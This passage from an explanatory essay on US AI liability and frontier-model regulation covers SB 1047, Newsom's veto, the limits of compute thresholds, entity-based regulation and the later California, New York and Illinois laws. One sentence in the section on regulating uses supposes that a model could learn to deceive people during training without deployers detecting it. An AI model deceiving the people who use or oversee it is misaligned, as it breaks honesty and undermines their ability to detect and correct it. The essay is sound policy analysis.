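SB 1047 would have reduced these problems by letting the Attorney General seek an injunction before a catastrophe, while the developer was still solvent, but the Attorney General would have had to learn of the danger in time.

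### The incentive not to investigate

Liability can discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their own models. Suppose a company's researchers suspect that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If they test it and confirm the suspicion, the results could later help victims prove that the model caused their injuries. The results would also show that the company knew of the risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. The company can avoid creating this evidence by not running the test. A company can cite its diligence to show that it took care, but Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to avoid finding out remains serious.

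He finds this especially disturbing for AI because the companies have so much of the expertise, and society depends on them to discover the risks. Makers of chemicals and cars have similar incentives, but regulators can order them to test and disclose. He does not think strict liability would solve the problem either. Juries would still punish a company that knew of a danger, and evidence that its model caused harm would become even more damaging to it. The need to prove causation can even reward riskier conduct. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it, but when a company publishes the weights, victims have less evidence of which model an attacker used.

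SB 1047 would have dealt with much of this problem. Because it required developers to test, keep records and report incidents, failing to investigate would itself have been a violation. A rigorous investigation would also have counted in the developer's favour. Marcus valued this feature because it made clear to companies that the quality of their internal investigations mattered. He hoped it would help prevent cases like that of the Ford Pinto, in which, as he put it, companies that should have known better fail to act.

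A weakness remained. Developers would largely have chosen their own tests, and plaintiffs could still have used the results against them, so a company wary of liability could have met the requirement with tests that were unlikely to find much. An outside auditor might have noticed, but the developer would have hired the auditor. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier companies founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and that these organisations rely on the companies' goodwill for access to models. As Calvin acknowledged, the bill did not provide for the government to test models itself. It therefore fell short of the independent oversight that Ramakrishnan now calls for.

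### Ball's liability shield

Ball sees tort liability as a threat. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, he set out to explain how the American liability system, "unchecked, could subsume AI". He has proposed that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer to meet their safety standards. Certified developers would in return be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. SB 1047 took the opposite approach by adding public duties and leaving victims' existing claims in place.

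Ramakrishnan's account suggests that one advantage of the shield is that a certified developer would have less reason to fear its own test results, because victims could not use them to win claims the shield had barred. The shield would also do little to weaken deterrence against harms large enough to bankrupt a developer, since tort law already deters those poorly.

The drawbacks would be much greater for harms that a developer could afford to pay for. Victims of misuse would lose their compensation, and the developer would have less reason to do more than the certificate required. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a conditional shield might be one way to balance innovation and safety, but they warn that it could lock in safety practices while knowledge of AI safety is still at an early stage. In 2026 Ramakrishnan gave another reason to keep tort claims even under substantial regulation: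 regulators may lack expertise or come under the industry's influence. Private certifiers could have the same weaknesses, and if one approved a careless developer, the shield would stop victims of misuse from asking a court to correct the mistake.

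## Why was the bill vetoed, and what should later state laws do differently?

Newsom did not cite the bill's liability provisions as a reason for vetoing it, though opponents had attacked them for months. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention reasonable care, lawsuits or the Attorney General's powers. The closest he came to discussing liability was writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", and he didn't say whether careless developers counted as bad actors. The veto is therefore weak evidence of what he thought about liability.

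### Newsom's reasons

Governor Newsom objected mainly to the test that decided which models the bill covered. It relied on the cost of training and the number of computations, and he wanted lawmakers to consider a system's actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

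He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

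Addressing the complaint about small dangerous models would require a law that covers more developers than SB 1047 did, while addressing the complaint about deployment would relieve large developers of duties for many ordinary products. Senator Wiener said in a statement from his office that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. In objecting that the bill covered basic functions, the governor also overlooked that a general-purpose model sold for summarizing emails may also be able to write malware. The bill's main duties concerned only catastrophic harm.

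Wiener added that the veto left AI companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was roughly true of legislation written for frontier AI, but on Ramakrishnan's account, negligence law still applied to the companies.

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a group of experts to work out guardrails for future legislation. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had publicly opposed the bill, would lead the group.

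### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the bill was wrong to use training compute as its trigger, because compute was becoming a worse guide to what a model could do. They don't object to rough proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train o1 to reason at length before replying. The same model does better on many tasks if it has more time to reason, which takes more computing power at the moment of use. SB 1047 counted only the operations used in training, so a developer could make a system more capable without bringing it any closer to the threshold. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. (Ball and Ramakrishnan place the release shortly after the veto.)

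The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Small models can therefore catch up quickly, but these results don't show that o1-mini could have caused a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan go only a little further, writing that models below the usual thresholds may well have "somewhat dangerous capabilities".

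Training compute is also hard to count. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the usual assumption was that about 99 percent of the computation went into the initial training on text. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later training used 10 to 20 percent and expected that share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat work after a training run fails.

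The answers could decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and 3 × 10^25 to generate training data with an older model. The main run alone is below the 10^26 threshold, but the two together are above it. If two states count differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Developers would also have a reason to keep the official count low, and regulators might have to audit their training practices to check it.

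SB 1047 let officials update the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even an expert regulator would be adjusting a worsening proxy. If the threshold stayed too low, it would eventually cover many companies behind the frontier and distract officials from the most serious risks.

Some risks do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build its own models, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Together, the models could pose a danger that neither poses alone, and a law that assessed each model separately could miss it.

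### Why not regulate uses or dangerous capabilities?

Newsom's concern with deployment points towards regulating how people use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such regulation should not be the first resort for frontier models. If a model learns to deceive people during training, the businesses that later use it will usually be unable to detect the problem and may be deceived themselves. Legislators also cannot predict all the uses of a general-purpose technology.

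Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules about use can burden far more people than rules for developers. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. This is a good argument against broad drafting, but a weaker one against a narrow rule for, say, AI systems that control power stations. They accept that some rules of that kind may be justified.

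Newsom's other suggestion, to regulate according to actual risk, would be hard to carry out because researchers disagree about which model properties are dangerous and how to measure them. These properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A law that applied only once a developer had found a dangerous capability would give the developer a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to help officials and the public learn about the risks, so they don't want it to apply only when the risks are already known.

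### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation as an alternative. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. Covered research is work toward broadly capable models, which excludes work on narrow systems such as image classifiers.

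They compare AI companies with banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker can rarely do anything to make a drug riskier once it has left the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each drug. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems after release and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

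Supervising the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A model-based law might require a developer to publish a safety report for each new model, and the legislature would then have to decide whether a modified version qualifies. An entity-based law could instead require the company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan support some form of mandatory transparency but take no position on stricter options, which range from compulsory risk protocols to the intensive supervision that governments apply to nuclear plants.

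The trigger could instead count only spending on computing power, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold. In one hybrid, the law would apply to any company that had trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, but would then regulate all of the company's risky activities. They call this a possible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

Three hypothetical developers show what difference the trigger makes:

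- **A large developer with a small model.** A company spends $3 billion a year on AI research. It trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 operations, for $15 million, and the model turns out to be exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. SB 1047 would not have covered the model. The $1 billion trigger covers the company, so a legislature could require it to test all its models, including this one.
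- **A small firm with a dangerous model.** A startup spends $40 million a year and trains a specialized biology model for $3 million. The model could help someone design a pathogen. Neither SB 1047 nor the $1 billion trigger covers it.
- **A mid-sized firm with a large model.** A company spends $400 million a year on research, including $150 million on computing power to train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have covered the model, but the $1 billion trigger does not cover the company. The hybrid does.

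Entity-based regulation therefore solves the problem that o1-mini revealed, but not the one Newsom raised about small, specialized models. A startup that built such a model would still owe reasonable care under negligence law, but it could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

### Two objections to entity-based regulation

A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion in other fields. Banking regulators, for example, check whether companies are under common control. Only a few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so attempts would be easy to notice.

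They take the second objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, and a law limited to the biggest spenders would miss most of the danger. They reply that the most advanced developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. Their reply justifies regulating frontier companies, but another law would have to cover the startup in the second example.

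### The state laws that followed

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), endorses the principles of the expert group that Newsom had convened. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the California and New York laws.

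All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law Newsom signed kept the compute threshold he had criticised but dropped the training-cost test. The RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test as well, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted California's coverage.

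The main duties are also similar. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly report to the state on risks from using such models internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and in California and New York the main civil penalties do not apply to them.

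The table lists the main differences, based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and, for the Illinois penalties, the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
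| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Distinctive duty | None | File a statement of ownership and contacts, and help pay for the regulator | Hire an independent auditor every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
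| Reference to due care | In the findings | In the findings | No opening findings |

The revenue test brings these laws closer to entity-based regulation, but that is not evidence that the Carnegie paper influenced them. They also cover much less than it proposed. Most of the duties still concern frontier models, so the $3 billion company in the first example could leave its small hacking model out of its framework. A company that spent $2 billion on research before selling anything would also avoid the heavier duties, because the laws measure revenue, but the $1 billion trigger would cover it.

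The laws settle one of the questions about how to count computation by including reinforcement learning and other later training in the total. They do not specify whether to include artificial data or failed runs, and they leave out computation done when the model is used. Because the three states chose the same definition, they have avoided most of the patchwork that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the result a de facto national standard.

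### What happened to the duty of care

None of the three laws revives SB 1047's enforceable duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, or its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. In SB 53, the idea appears only in the legislature's findings, which state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Ramakrishnan quotes this finding in his 2026 article and notes that the RAISE Act has the same one. Findings create no legal duty, because they only explain why the legislature acted. But both laws preserve duties under other law, so developers in California and New York still owe whatever care negligence law requires. Illinois developers presumably do too, since courts usually don't read a statute as abolishing common-law duties unless it clearly does so.

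The earlier example of the water utility shows how much weaker the new laws are. Under SB 1047, the developer that released its model without its competitors' safeguards would have faced a penalty of up to $20 million and a possible claim for damages and an injunction. Under SB 53, the careless release would not itself be a violation, but California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer had promised those safeguards in its framework and failed to use them. A developer that had promised less might owe nothing. The utility could still sue for negligence, and a broken promise in the framework would help its case. Because SB 53 has no statutory duty of care, these private lawsuits matter more than they would have under SB 1047.

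SB 53 was stronger in earlier drafts. California State Assembly analyses show that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and that one version would have required outside audits from 2030. Illinois has now adopted an audit requirement. Auditors there cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must give them the unredacted documents they need. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's concern that outside experts are often too close to the companies. But the auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe enough to release.

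Ramakrishnan cites both SB 53 and the RAISE Act in his 2026 article, but he still calls the ex ante regulation of these models "anemic". He also lists ways for legislatures to strengthen liability. A developer that wrongfully injured someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or had failed to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not used such evaluators, or had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer took and that would probably have prevented the disaster.

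These measures would penalize ignorance more heavily, and executives would still face personal liability if their company went bankrupt. Ramakrishnan thinks the measures deserve study but doubts that they could fully counteract liability's perverse incentives, so he also wants ex ante regulation.
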